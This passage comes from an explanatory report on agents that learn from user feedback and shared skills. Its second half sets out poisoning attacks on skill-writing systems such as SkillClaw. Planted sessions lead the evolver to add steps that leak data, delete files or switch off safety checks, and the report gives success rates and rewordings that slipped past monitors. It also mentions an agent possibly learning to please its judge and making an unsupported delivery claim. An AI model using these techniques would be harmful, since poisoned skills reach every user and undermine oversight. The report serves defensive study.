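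The shared agent also learned faster than separate agents for each user, which needed 15.0 sessions with both signals. Pooling helped here even though the three users wanted different things, but their preferences were simple enough to check with basic tests, such as whether a grading comment had at least 100 tokens. Two systems that stored notes in memory without changing the weights needed 14.5 and 14.9 sessions, so most of the benefit did not depend on retraining.

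Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, but its own developers supplied the hints. For example, if the model called a tool that didn't exist, that one failed call among hundreds would barely affect the final reward. Cursor therefore inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with the reminder.

Real users supplied both signals in a study of Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. The reward depended on where the model ranked the product the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 for any place outside the top ten. A reply in an invalid format received −1, which closes the kind of loophole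 that Composer found.

The researchers then trained the model on customers' follow-up messages. A language model sorted 8,249 of them by type and explained what the agent should have done better. Only 8% openly criticised the agent for ignoring a stated requirement. In 66%, the customer added a condition that the agent could have worked out from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense. The researchers discarded messages that only changed the subject.

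| Training | Bought product ranked first | Follow-up problem resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 55% |
| Purchases only | 41% | 57% |
| Follow-ups only | 28% | 60% |
| Purchases, then follow-ups | 42% | 60% |

Training on purchases improved what the model recommended, and training on follow-ups improved how it responded to customers' wishes, but neither signal helped much with the other skill. The tests used old logs, so no customer saw the new replies. An AI judge decided whether a reply had resolved the problem. The same judge model had labelled the training messages, so the agent may have learned partly to write replies that the judge rates highly.

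In one published example, a customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original agent listed sets that would all arrive the next day. The trained agent's reply included sets from two of the same brands and stated that they supported 30-minute express delivery. The judge counted the problem as resolved, but the example contains no evidence that the delivery claim was true. A customer would have found out only after paying, so a purchase, like an accepted edit, comes too early to reflect any disappointment.

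### One piece of feedback per task

Users rarely judge several attempts at the same job. If someone dislikes a report, the agent learns that it was poor but has no better one to learn from. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gets round this by letting the agent practise in private.

The system saves a copy of the files before each task. The agent makes one attempt, and the user gives a score and a comment. Later, when the computer is free, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies. A frozen version of the original model writes a marking scheme from the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback, then marks the seven attempts against it. Training favours attempts that score above the group's average.

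The marker tends to be too generous, but an error that affects all seven attempts equally makes no difference. If it adds 0.2 to every mark, the average also rises by 0.2, and each mark stays the same distance from it. The user's own score doesn't include this error, so the system leaves it out of the average. Otherwise, a first attempt that the user marked 0.6 would look worse than a private attempt that the marker gave 0.7, even if the private one deserved only 0.5.

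Errors that differ between attempts do matter, but Tan and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If no mark is wrong by more than ε, apart from the shared generosity, the attempt with the highest mark is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the marker can underrate the best attempt by ε and overrate a rival by ε. With ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, so extra attempts are worthwhile if the best of seven beats a single attempt by more than 0.1 on average.

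The researchers built streams of 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, with a language model acting as the user. On a 100-point scale, a small agent trained this way scored 10.66 points higher than its untrained version across the research tasks and 4.54 points higher across the office tasks. Training only on the attempts that the user saw raised the research score by 5.63 points but lowered the office score by 0.44. A method that wrote skills and left the weights unchanged lowered the scores by 1.07 and 6.50 points, partly because small models often failed to read or follow the skills.

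Tan and colleagues also ran two short tests, one with half the feedback removed and another with as much as 80% of it misleading. The agent still did better than the untrained version and a version whose marking scheme ignored the user. The marking scheme also draws on the task and the agent's work, which limits the effect of a misleading comment. But nobody has yet tried the method with real users, and the simulated user checked each finished file against a hidden list of requirements, far more carefully than most people would.

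### When one kind of feedback is corrupt

Combining several signals requires deciding how far to trust each. OpenAI had to set the weight of the thumbs ratings by hand. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaces such weights with a statistical model, which assumes that one hidden reward function lies behind all the feedback. For each kind of feedback, a formula gives the probability of that feedback if a given reward function were the true one. For choices between pairs, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A neural network is then used to find reward functions that make all the feedback together probable. The method still requires judgments about trust, because each formula contains an assumption about how reliable that kind of feedback is.

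Baur and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. In two simulated tasks, an agent had to find its way across a small grid. It learned from 64 choices between pairs of routes, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration of a good route. The researchers corrupted one kind of feedback at a time, while the system still treated it as sound.

The agent kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the choices, ratings or stop signals were corrupt, but only 38% in one task and 50% in the other when the demonstration was corrupt. An agent that learned from the corrupt demonstration alone kept 19% and 10%, so the other feedback gave some protection. Corrupting all four kinds together did about as much harm as corrupting just the demonstration. These figures are averages over ten runs and have wide margins of error.

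The feedback was synthetic, and the corruption was mostly random noise rather than an attempt to steer the agent toward a particular behavior. Within those limits, the result is a reason to be cautious about directive feedback. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent of a demonstration is a user's rewrite of its code, which shows the agent exactly what to do. A system that gives these corrections more weight than clicks will learn faster from competent users, but it will also reproduce incompetent users' mistakes more closely.

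## SkillClaw: pooling many users' sessions into shared instructions

Cursor uses what it learns from users to update a model's weights. SkillClaw, a system that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published in April 2026, instead edits skills, the instructions that agents load for recurring tasks. It works with OpenClaw and similar agents that people run on their own machines. Each user usually installs and maintains these skills alone, so what one agent learns doesn't reach the others. For example, an agent may find out after five failed attempts that a calendar program accepts only one date format, but the discovery is lost when the session ends, and a colleague's agent makes the same five mistakes the next day. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect such discoveries from everyone's sessions and pass them on to all users.

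*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts a skill can have: a main instruction document, supporting material such as templates or scripts, and conditions for using it. In SkillClaw, the conditions are a description of two to four sentences. The agent sees a catalogue of skills and loads the ones that seem relevant to the task.

### From one day's sessions to the next day's skills

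During the day, a small program on each user's machine sits between the agent and its language model and records every session, including the result of each tool call. Ma and colleagues want this detail because most failures caused by a skill are procedural. A wrong argument format or a missing check can ruin a task without showing in the final answer.

The program uploads the records to the group's shared storage. A language model summarises each session in 8 to 15 sentences, and the system groups the sessions by the skill they used. Sessions that used no skill form their own group.

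An AI agent called the evolver then works through the groups. For each skill, it can refine the text, create a new skill for a recurring problem that no skill covers, or skip. It is instructed to favour small edits, keep the parts that successful sessions support, and work out whether a failure came from the skill, the agent or the environment. For example, if a skill already gives the right network address and the agent ignored it, the evolver should leave the address in place. When in doubt, it should skip.

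At night, the system tests each proposed change to a skill on users' idle machines. It picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions, runs them with the old and new versions, and has a language model compare the results. If the new version does better, every user gets it the next morning. If not, the system keeps it on file but doesn't release it.

### Why it helps to compare users

Suppose the spreadsheet agent has a skill for importing bank statements. It works in all 20 sessions from Leeds and fails in 9 of 10 sessions from Lyon. Someone who saw sessions from only one city could miss the problem or discard a skill that works elsewhere. Comparing the two groups shows that the French files separate columns with semicolons, so the evolver can add one line about semicolons and leave the rest of the skill unchanged.

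Ma and colleagues call this a natural ablation. An ablation normally removes one part of a system to see what it contributed, but every session in this group used the skill. The comparison shows where the skill fails, not whether the agent would have done better without it. The sessions also differ in several ways at once. If the Lyon office also has older banking software, the evolver could attribute a fault to the software when the semicolons caused it. The overnight test gives some protection, since an edit based on the wrong diagnosis is unlikely to help.

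### Six nights with a file check

Ma and colleagues simulated a deployment with eight concurrent users over six days. Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's language models, ran the agents, wrote the skills and judged the tests. The tasks came from a benchmark that Ding, Dai and colleagues introduced in *WildClawBench* (2026). The benchmark has 60 tasks in six categories, and Ma and colleagues reported results for four of the categories.

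In the search category, many early failures occurred because agents tried to open files that weren't where they expected, not because of the searching itself. After the first day, the evolver proposed a skill with the instruction to check that a file exists before reading it. The skill passed its test, and the search score rose from 22.73% to 30.00%.

The evolver then tried to build on this. On the second night, it proposed listing the parent folder and checking the spelling of the file name. On the fourth night, it proposed a stricter check that combined both ideas, and on the sixth, a search of the whole working directory for the missing file. All three proposals failed the test, as did a skill for planning searches on a limited budget, which it proposed on the fifth night.

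In the social category, the only successful change was to a skill for summarising Slack messages from several departments into a brief for the board. The evolver turned a loose description into ordered steps that filter more strictly by project and prioritise figures from the finance department.

| Category | Tasks in benchmark | Day 1 | Day 6 | Score rose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6 | 54.01% | 60.34% | night 1 |
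| Search and retrieval | 11 | 22.73% | 34.55% | nights 1 and 3 |
| Creative work | 11 | 11.57% | 21.80% | night 1 |
| Safety | 10 | 24.00% | 32.00% | night 4 |

### Can the skills get worse?

The daily scores that Ma and colleagues report cannot fall, because each is the best result so far, carried forward until a test produces a higher one. This is why the social score is exactly 60.34% for five days in a row. The absence of any decline therefore doesn't support their argument that, because the system accepts only improvements, the deployed skills do not degrade over time.

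Two of the rises followed nights with no new skill text. On the third night, the system retested the existing search skills, got a higher reading and raised the score from 30.00% to 34.55%. On the fourth night, a retest of the existing safety skills raised that score from 24% to 32% in the same way. The system also retested the social skills on three nights, but those results did not beat the record, so the daily scores did not change.

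Keeping only the best test score makes skills appear to improve through chance alone. Suppose a set of skills has a true score of 30%, and each test gives either 27% or 33% with equal probability. The first score is 30% on average. After six tests of the same unchanged skills, the best score is 33% unless all six came out low, which has a 1 in 64 chance.

The search rise of 4.55 points equals half a task, and the safety rise of 8 points equals 0.8 of a task. When Ding and colleagues ran four other models three times each, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was between 0.9 and 4.9 points for search and between 0.6 and 2.3 for safety. Chance could easily explain the search rise, but it is a less likely explanation for the safety rise. On the previous three nights, the system had accepted edits about handling failed code uploads, while the safety score stayed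 at 24%. Those edits may have made a real improvement that only showed up in the retest.

On the first night, scores rose by 6.33 points in social tasks and 10.23 points in creative tasks. These rises followed real edits and are well above the spread that Ding and colleagues measured in those categories. The true spread may be wider than their figures suggest, since they give GPT 5.4 a social score of 87.6% in one comparison and an average of 69.0% in another.

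The overnight tests are also weak because they use tasks from the same sessions that prompted the edit, so a skill can pass by fitting those tasks too closely. In one coding example, the improved skill included an instruction to look in nearby folders when a file was missing, and the agent found a file called "gt_boxes.json". The "gt" often stands for ground truth, or the correct answers. Ding and colleagues keep the answers out of the agent's reach until it has finished, so the file may have been harmless. But a skill that included the location of the answers would easily pass the overnight test. A better check would run the first and last sets of skills several times each on tasks the evolver had no access to, and compare the averages.

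Even an imperfect test is much better than none. The evolver proposed new text 19 times across the four categories and six nights, and only six of the proposals passed. Untested skills can do damage. When Ding and colleagues gave four models the three most downloaded skills for each category, all four scored higher on coding and creative work but lower on safety. In *EvoClawBench* (2026), which tests skills that agents write from their own runs, GPT-5.4's score in OpenClaw dropped from 18.63 to 1.14 when it used such skills. In a different harness, the same model scored above 96 with or without them.

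But the released software skips the test and publishes new skills straight to the group unless the operator turns validation on, according to the project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *SkillClaw*. A test of whether the task succeeds also may not detect an unsafe step in a skill that completes the task. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tried 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, including SkillClaw, on a mix of ordinary and malicious tasks, and all 21 stored unsafe procedures.

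### A smaller test, and what is missing

Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled test with three requests. After one round of editing, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, for basic extraction from 21.7% to 69.6%, and for working out deadlines from 41.1% to 48.0%. The average rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. The agent had failed to save the report because it lacked a detail such as the right folder or format, which one sentence in a skill can supply. Working out deadlines takes more judgement, which is harder to write down. Because the test used only three requests, all designed around failures from the main experiment, it shows that the mechanism can work but is a poor guide to how often it will.

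Neither experiment tested whether pooling helps. To test that, Ma and colleagues would have needed a comparison in which each of the eight users had their own evolver and set of skills. Wang and colleagues compared shared and separate agents in their work on OpenClaw-RL and found that the shared one learned faster, but they used only three simulated users.

Users' opinions also played little part in the main experiment. Each benchmark task starts with a single request, and the agent then works alone until it finishes or runs out of time. SkillClaw therefore learned from error messages and tool results, but had no user remarks like "you left out December", which might have helped a good deal.

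### A verdict or a correction

In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), the bank-service agent keeps its rules in a memory and learned much more from corrections than from verdicts alone. Tablan and colleagues tested the agent with and without this memory and let it search about 700 policy documents in both cases, so the comparison shows what the rules add to ordinary document search. The main results are for Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers.

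| Feedback after each attempt | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 | Solved again on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 | not reported |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Right or wrong, plus a correction after failures | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |

Suppose a customer reports a stolen card, and the bank's policy is to freeze the account before issuing a new one. The agent issues the card without freezing the account and fails. With only a verdict, it learns that this was wrong, and it may try several other wrong approaches next. A correction would let it write down the rule immediately. The researchers designed the experiment so that, after a failure with no correction, the agent could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved, the agent with verdicts solved 5 and the agent with corrections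 solved 22.

The two percentages in the last column cover different tasks, so the apparent advantage of verdicts may be misleading. An agent that learns from verdicts mostly repeats solutions it found by itself. Corrections also give it rules for tasks it could not have solved alone, and those rules may be harder to apply when a new customer describes the problem differently. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%, and the agent repeated 83% of its successes. The researchers did not test verdicts alone with this model, to save money.

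The rules also worked for models that had not written them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, more than with its own. With Mistral Large's memory, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4%. A group whose members use different models can therefore share written instructions, which is a practical advantage over changes to weights.

All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. The corrections they used were always right, but in an office a correction might come from a user who is mistaken or describing a personal habit.

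### What to share and what to keep personal

SkillClaw's evolver has instructions to record facts about the environment, such as network addresses, file formats and tool quirks, which tend to be the same for everyone who uses the same software. But guidance that doesn't apply to everyone can easily get in too, as the Slack summary shows. Giving priority to the finance department's figures may be right for one company's board and wrong for another's.

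The evolver is also poorly equipped to recognize one user's personal habit. Ma and colleagues describe session files to it that have fields for the task, skills, errors and quality scores, but none for the user. Ten complaints from one person with unusual tastes could look like the same problem reported by ten people.

Personalised agents avoid this by keeping a separate memory for each user. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, PAHF, which stores each user's preferences as short notes. The agent asks before acting if a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, and it updates the notes if the user corrects it afterwards. In the paper's example, Kate likes Coke, prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later switches from tea to coffee. Averaging her notes with everyone else's would make the agent worse for her without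 improving it for anyone else.

PAHF was tested with 40 simulated users of a household robot, whose preferences changed partway through. By the end, an agent without memory chose correctly 44.8% of the time. An agent that could ask questions but did not learn from corrections scored 35.7%, because it trusted its old notes and had stopped asking. An agent that learned only from corrections scored 68.3%, and one that could also ask questions scored 68.8%. In a simulated shop with 20 users, the agent that only asked questions beat the one without memory, but corrections again made a large difference.

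Liang and colleagues also prove that corrections limit the mistakes an agent makes when a user's preferences change. If the requests are otherwise clear and the agent fixes its notes after the first mistake following each change, K changes cause at most K mistakes, however many tasks there are. Without corrections, the agent can't tell that the preferences have changed, so its mistakes keep growing with the number of tasks.

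A shared agent can use private notes alongside shared skills. When it isn't clear where a correction belongs, the cautious choice is to keep it in the private notes of the user who made it until several other users ask for the same thing.

Unlike a mistake in a private note, a mistake in a shared skill affects everyone who loads it. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that reviewers of a lasting change must look beyond the task that prompted it. They compared eight existing systems against a list of responsibilities and found 15 cases in which a system met a responsibility only partly or could not be shown to meet it. Fourteen of these concerned recording how skills are used and controlling how they change.

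### What uploaded sessions reveal

SkillClaw needs detailed records to find procedural faults, and these records contain private information. When someone asks an agent to list tasks from recent Slack messages, the record includes messages from colleagues who never agreed to share them. Other sessions may contain customer files, medical appointments or passwords. The system cuts each value to about 400 characters before the evolver sees a record, but it does this to save space, and a password easily fits within that limit. The evolver's published instructions contain no rule about removing personal details, and Ma and colleagues do not discuss privacy.

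Information can leak at several points. In the documented setup, each member's program connects to the group's shared storage, and the dashboard can display the sessions behind a change, so colleagues may be able to read each other's work. The evolver might copy a client's name or an internal address into a skill, which then goes to every user. The overnight tests could run one person's task on another person's machine. These tests must also run in a sealed copy of the working environment, or the agent might send the same email again.

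A single user can run the whole loop on one machine without uploading anything to a group. *MaskClaw* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for privacy rules. If a user corrects the agent for showing a phone number to an outsider, the system turns the correction into a rule, checks it against decisions set aside for testing, and then saves it in that user's local memory. Working locally keeps the data on the user's machine but gives up the comparison between users.

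For teams that do want to share, Alibaba Cloud describes combining SkillClaw with a registry where a company can review skills before distributing them. The review can catch a client's name in a finished skill, but by then the session that contained it is already in shared storage. Removing names and passwords before the upload would protect people better, but it may also remove the detail that explains a failure. If an agent fails because a customer's name contains an apostrophe, a record with the name blacked out will not show why.

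A team could also require that sessions from several users support a change before it enters a shared skill. This would keep out most personal habits and most details that appear in only one person's sessions. It would do little against someone who uploads planted sessions from several accounts.

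## Planted sessions in SkillClaw and a check on who contributed them

SkillClaw turns its users' sessions into skills that everyone's agent follows, so anyone who can contribute sessions has some influence over other people's agents. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker could exploit this influence. In their attack, PoisonedEvolution, the attacker plants sessions, and SkillClaw's own evolver writes the harmful instruction after reading them, so the attacker never edits a skill.

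The attacker in the study is an ordinary user, possibly with Sybil accounts. This user can read the shared skills and upload sessions, but can't edit skills, see other people's sessions or read the evolver's instructions. A real attacker would know more, because Ma and colleagues have published those instructions.

### How a planted step becomes an instruction

Suppose the attacker wants the spreadsheet agent to send a copy of every finished sheet to an outside address. Chen and colleagues list three conditions for success. SkillClaw has to accept the planted sessions, the evolver has to count the upload as useful, and the upload has to remain when the evolver condenses many sessions into a short instruction.

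Planted sessions get in easily because they concern ordinary tasks. Getting the evolver to attribute a task's success to the planted action is harder, because a session can contain dozens of actions and the evolver skips doubtful changes. An upload with no apparent reason looks like an accident or one person's habit, so the planted sessions have to make the upload look like the reason the task succeeded.

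Chen and colleagues tested this by presenting the same harmful step in three ways, with 25 trials of each. When they inserted it at one point in otherwise normal sessions, it reached the skill in 8 trials. When they scattered it in fragments with no clear purpose, it reached the skill in 11. When they tied it to the successful outcome in the sessions, it reached the skill in all 25.

The third condition depends on how well the step fits the skill. A version written in terms of spreadsheet work survived in all 25 trials, and a vaguer one survived in 18. A version that put the step in a side channel, away from the main work, never survived. These versions differed in several ways, so the test can't separate the effects of wording and placement.

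### Three sessions are enough

The main experiment used 300 logs of an agent working on spreadsheet tasks. Each trial gave the evolver 27 of these ordinary sessions and three planted ones, and let it revise the spreadsheet skill once. The researchers tested six language models as the evolver. The planted steps covered four kinds of harm: leaking sensitive data, deleting source files, fetching software from a source the attacker controls, and switching off safety checks.

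The harmful step ended up in the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. Two of the models included it every time. GPT-5.4 was the most resistant, but it still included the step in 70 of 100 trials. It included the change of software source in only 7 of 25 trials, but the switched-off safety checks in 24 of 25.

A further series with one model varied the number of planted sessions and the size of the batch.

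| Planted sessions | Sessions in the batch | Planted share | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The number of planted sessions matters much more than their share. One planted session in 30 is about the same share as three in 100, but the attack succeeded in 20% of trials with one planted session and 88% with three. The 97 honest sessions never mention the planted step, so they contain no evidence against it. Adding honest users therefore gives much less protection than it would in a vote.

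The attack also worked on Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each session separately and then merges the lessons in several stages. The researchers used sessions that seemed to have failed because the harmful step was missing. That step reached the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Steps that deleted files did so in 124 of 150 trials, but steps that switched off safety checks did so in only 28, probably because relaxing a check is not a plausible fix for a failed spreadsheet. In SkillClaw, switching off safety checks had worked most often, in 146 of 150 trials, so a filter designed around the attacks that work best on one system could miss those that work on another.

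### What the trials left out

The 91% figure measures only how often the new skill contained the planted step, not how often data was stolen. The planted steps used dummy addresses and files, and no agent carried them out. For a step to do harm, an agent would have to load the skill, follow it and get past any limits on its access to files or the network.

Chen and colleagues also switched off two optional parts of SkillClaw: a model that judges session quality and the overnight test of new skills. The test might have stopped some attacks, since secretly sending a sheet elsewhere doesn't make a new version score higher. But a harmful step could still pass if the same edit included a real improvement. The test also doesn't check who supplied the evidence, and some of its tasks may come from the attacker's sessions.

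Task scores might not reveal the poisoning either. An agent with a poisoned spreadsheet skill fully solved 20 of 100 tasks, compared with 18 without any skill. That difference is too small to show that the skill helped, but a team watching the scores would have seen nothing wrong.

### A gate that counts contributors

SkillClaw pools sessions because, as Ma and colleagues argue, one user rarely provides enough evidence to separate a general improvement from a personal fix. Repetition across sessions makes a lesson credible, but an attacker can fake it. For example, the evolver must leave network addresses in a skill alone unless several sessions fail with the old address and succeed with a new one. Changing the address is right when a company has moved its server, but several planted sessions could show the same pattern. If the evolver ignored such patterns, it could not learn from a real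 move.

Chen and colleagues propose a gate that checks who is behind the repetition. A change can enter a skill only with support from at least three users in three distinct clusters, which are groups of sessions that appear to have separate origins. The gate rejects a change if one source supplies most of the support, and it counts closely matching text against the change. In a pilot, the gate cut the attack's success from 25 of 25 trials to 0 of 25.

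This result is less impressive than it sounds, because all 25 attacks came from a single cluster and a rule that requires three clusters was bound to reject them. The gate did accept the one legitimate change tested, which was backed by five varied sessions. But a gate that wrongly rejected half of all legitimate changes would pass that test half the time.

The gate can wrongly reject good repairs because local knowledge often comes from one place. If it treated each office as a cluster, it would reject the correct repair for Lyon's semicolon-separated bank files, however many people there needed it. The team could still put the repair in a skill that only Lyon uses, where a mistake would affect fewer people.

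An attacker can try to pass the gate with Sybil accounts that seem unrelated. This is hard in a firm where every account belongs to a known employee, but much easier on a public service with free registration. The pilot also took as given which sessions supported which change. SkillClaw would need new records to establish this, because its session files don't name the user.

A digital signature on the finished skill would not help, because the authorised evolver did write it. Chen and colleagues want the provenance of each change to include the sessions for and against it, the groups of contributors, the version of the evolver and the exact edit. *EVISKILL* (2026) describes a system that keeps the evidence with each revision and replays it to filter out unsupported edits.

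Replays could also test whether a step contributed to a task's success. If the spreadsheet task still succeeds when the agent skips the upload, the upload did not cause the success. This test would directly address the attack's hardest condition, and it would work even if the planted sessions came from accounts that looked unrelated.

### SkillJack: harm that is harder to see in the finished skill

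Screening the finished skills can be less effective than screening the sessions, though a team might prefer it because skills are shorter. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 65 session records that described a harmful action as routine work. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of these records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX extracted from them.

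Part of that fall may come from how the researchers counted. The 65 records produced 264 skills, some of which may contain only harmless steps. If each record produced exactly one harmful skill, a perfect judge would flag 65 of 264, or about 25%, which is still well above the observed 11.4%. Harmless-sounding names and descriptions seem to explain some of the gap. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the code and 10% when it also saw the name and description.

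SkillJack also shows why deleting a planted session may not be enough. In a test with 25 tasks, the agent chose a skill that the researchers' detectors counted as harmful in 10 cases. After the researchers deleted the planted records, it still did so in 8, because SkillX stores skills separately from those records. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend linking each skill to its sources, so that removing a source triggers a review of every skill that came from it.

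While Chen and colleagues tested a check on contributors, Ying and colleagues tested a review of new skills and a monitor that blocks risky actions as the agent works. On 15 tasks, harmful skills still had an effect in one case with the review alone, none with the monitor alone, and two with both. The researchers suspect that the review changed which skills the agent chose, and that those skills led to actions missing from the monitor's list. With such small numbers, the difference could also be due to chance.

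On a second system, Anything2Skill, the same monitor left the rate at 85% because its skills described the actions in different words. The researchers then expanded the monitor's list from 16 patterns to 54, and the rate fell to 20%, or 5% with the review added. Since they chose the new patterns after seeing the failures, attacks with new wording might still get through. They also didn't measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate work. All these tests used one language model and scored the chosen skills or proposed actions, so they don't show how often a live system would be harmed.

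### SkillPoison: true lessons applied too widely

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which every session is a real, verified success. The attacker selects sessions in which a certain habit was correct and adds notes that credit the habit for the result. The skill then recommends the habit without stating the conditions that made it correct.

Removing duplicate rows, for example, makes sense in a list of customers, but in a list of payments two identical rows may be two real purchases. If all the selected sessions concern customer lists, the evolver may write "remove duplicate rows before adding up", and the accountant's totals will be too low. No session contains a false statement or a harmful act. Replaying the customer tasks without this step would not expose the attack either, because the step did help there, so the team would have to test the skill on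 payments too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on language and coding tasks. In the strongest result, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the attack made Trace2Skill fail 95.71% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. The figure for another system, AutoSkill, was 17.86% on the same test. On coding tasks, the figures for the two systems were 30.56% and 36.64%.

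The attacker in these experiments was unusually powerful. Each skill came from 15 sessions that the attacker had selected and annotated, whereas PoisonedEvolution had to compete with 27 honest sessions. Zhang and colleagues report that the sessions passed verification and a check of their wording. The researchers did not test a defence designed for the attack. They conclude that systems need to preserve the conditions under which a lesson applies.

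The comparison with the earlier attacks shows how much the results depend on the setting. In a preliminary test, PoisonedEvolution never produced the complete target behaviour in 18 attempts, and SkillJack produced it in 3 of 18. But in the main experiment, where every method had the same number of successful sessions, PoisonedEvolution reached 93.55% on the sentence test with Trace2Skill.

Defences that learn from experience can overgeneralise too. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that correctly identifies a real attack but learns too broad a rule from it, so it refuses legitimate requests as well as blocking the attack.

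### Releasing a skill in stages

None of these checks is reliable enough to justify giving every new skill to everyone at once. Chen and colleagues recommend staged release, reversible versions and limits on what the agent may do. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a detailed procedure:

1. The team freezes the proposed change, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the test.
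2. It compares the old and new versions on fresh tasks that had no part in producing the change.
3. It checks fixed requirements, such as which tools and data the agent may use. A high score can't make up for a violation.
4. It releases the change to a small group and watches what happens.
5. It gives the change to everyone only if the trial goes well.

The comparison should include a fixed earlier version as well as the current one, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed. If each release is allowed to be one point worse than the last at some protected task, twenty releases could lower the score by twenty points without any of them failing its test. Lonkar supports the statistical part of the procedure with proofs and a simulation, but has not tried it on a real agent.

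A trial group limits the damage, though it may be too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose ten people run a total of 30 sessions with a new skill. If the harmful step occurs in one session in 20, the chance that it occurs at least once in the trial is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If it occurs in one in 500, the chance is only about 6%. Someone also has to look for the step, because copying a file may not cause a visible error.

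Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tested a gate of this kind without an attacker. The agent could not see new skills until they had passed a format check, a trial on separate tasks and a review by a language model. The system then tested them together, because two harmless skills can give conflicting advice. After five rounds, the agent solved 72% of the tasks that had produced its skills, compared with 50% for an agent that accepted every skill. Removing the trial on separate tasks lowered the gate's score by ten points, more than removing any other part. However, most of the gate measures task success, so only the language model's review could catch a harmful step that leaves success unchanged.

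### What a rollback can restore

Deleting a bad sentence from a skill is easy, but later skills may already have incorporated it. In the ungated version of the experiment by Shang and colleagues, the success rate peaked at 62.3% and then fell by 12.3 points as more skills accumulated. Removing the eight skills at fault recovered 1.7 points. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered 6.7 points in total, but this required records of which skills the system was reading when it wrote each new one, and existing skill libraries don't keep them.

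These figures are rough because each score comes from 50 tasks run three times, so 1.7 points amounts to two or three runs. Still, the mechanism is easy to follow. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program led to two more faulty skills, and both kept causing failures after the original was gone.

Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but that is true only if skills are removed one at a time. The model's weights never changed, so restoring the entire library as it was at the peak would bring back the agent that scored 62.3%, though it would also remove every useful skill added since. To do this, a team needs dated copies of the whole library and a way to find out when the planted sessions arrived. SkillClaw can store earlier versions of each skill along with the evidence for them, but its workspace keeps this history between rounds only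 if the operator sets it to.

Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse what the agent has already done outside the system. If a skill has sent client files to a stranger, the firm can stop further leaks but can't get the files back.

### Evidence that a poisoned skill creates for itself

SkillClaw's next round of learning uses sessions in which agents followed the current skills. Suppose three planted sessions put the upload step into the spreadsheet skill on Monday night. On Tuesday, agents working for 80 employees in three cities use the skill to complete 150 tasks, uploading a sheet each time. The evolver then has 150 successful sessions that contain the step. Because it preserves whatever successful sessions support, it may protect the step from later edits.

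The gate would not catch this either, because the new sessions come from 80 real people in three offices, none of whom has done anything suspicious. All the apparent support still traces back to three planted sessions, and the other sessions repeat the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it, because each trial ended after one revision. They suggest recording which version of a skill influenced each session and testing tasks without the skill. A team could then refuse to count a session as support for an instruction the agent had already been given. The upload would still have only its original three supporters on Tuesday evening.

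In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed a related effect over several rounds with coding agents that write their own tools. Instead of planting sessions, the attacker published harmful skills in a shared library, and the agents copied the harmful code into new skills. After the researchers removed the original skills, agents based on three of the six models kept producing new ones that contained the harmful code. Agents based on the worst-affected model added a new harmful skill in 68% of tasks in the fifth round. Adding a standing instruction that discouraged this kind of copying kept the rate at or below 6.7%, but the instruction addresses only one form of the attack.

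Few experiments follow an agent for that long. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair the skills and memories derived from a bad one, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

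## One user's votes: planting false claims and insecure code through ratings

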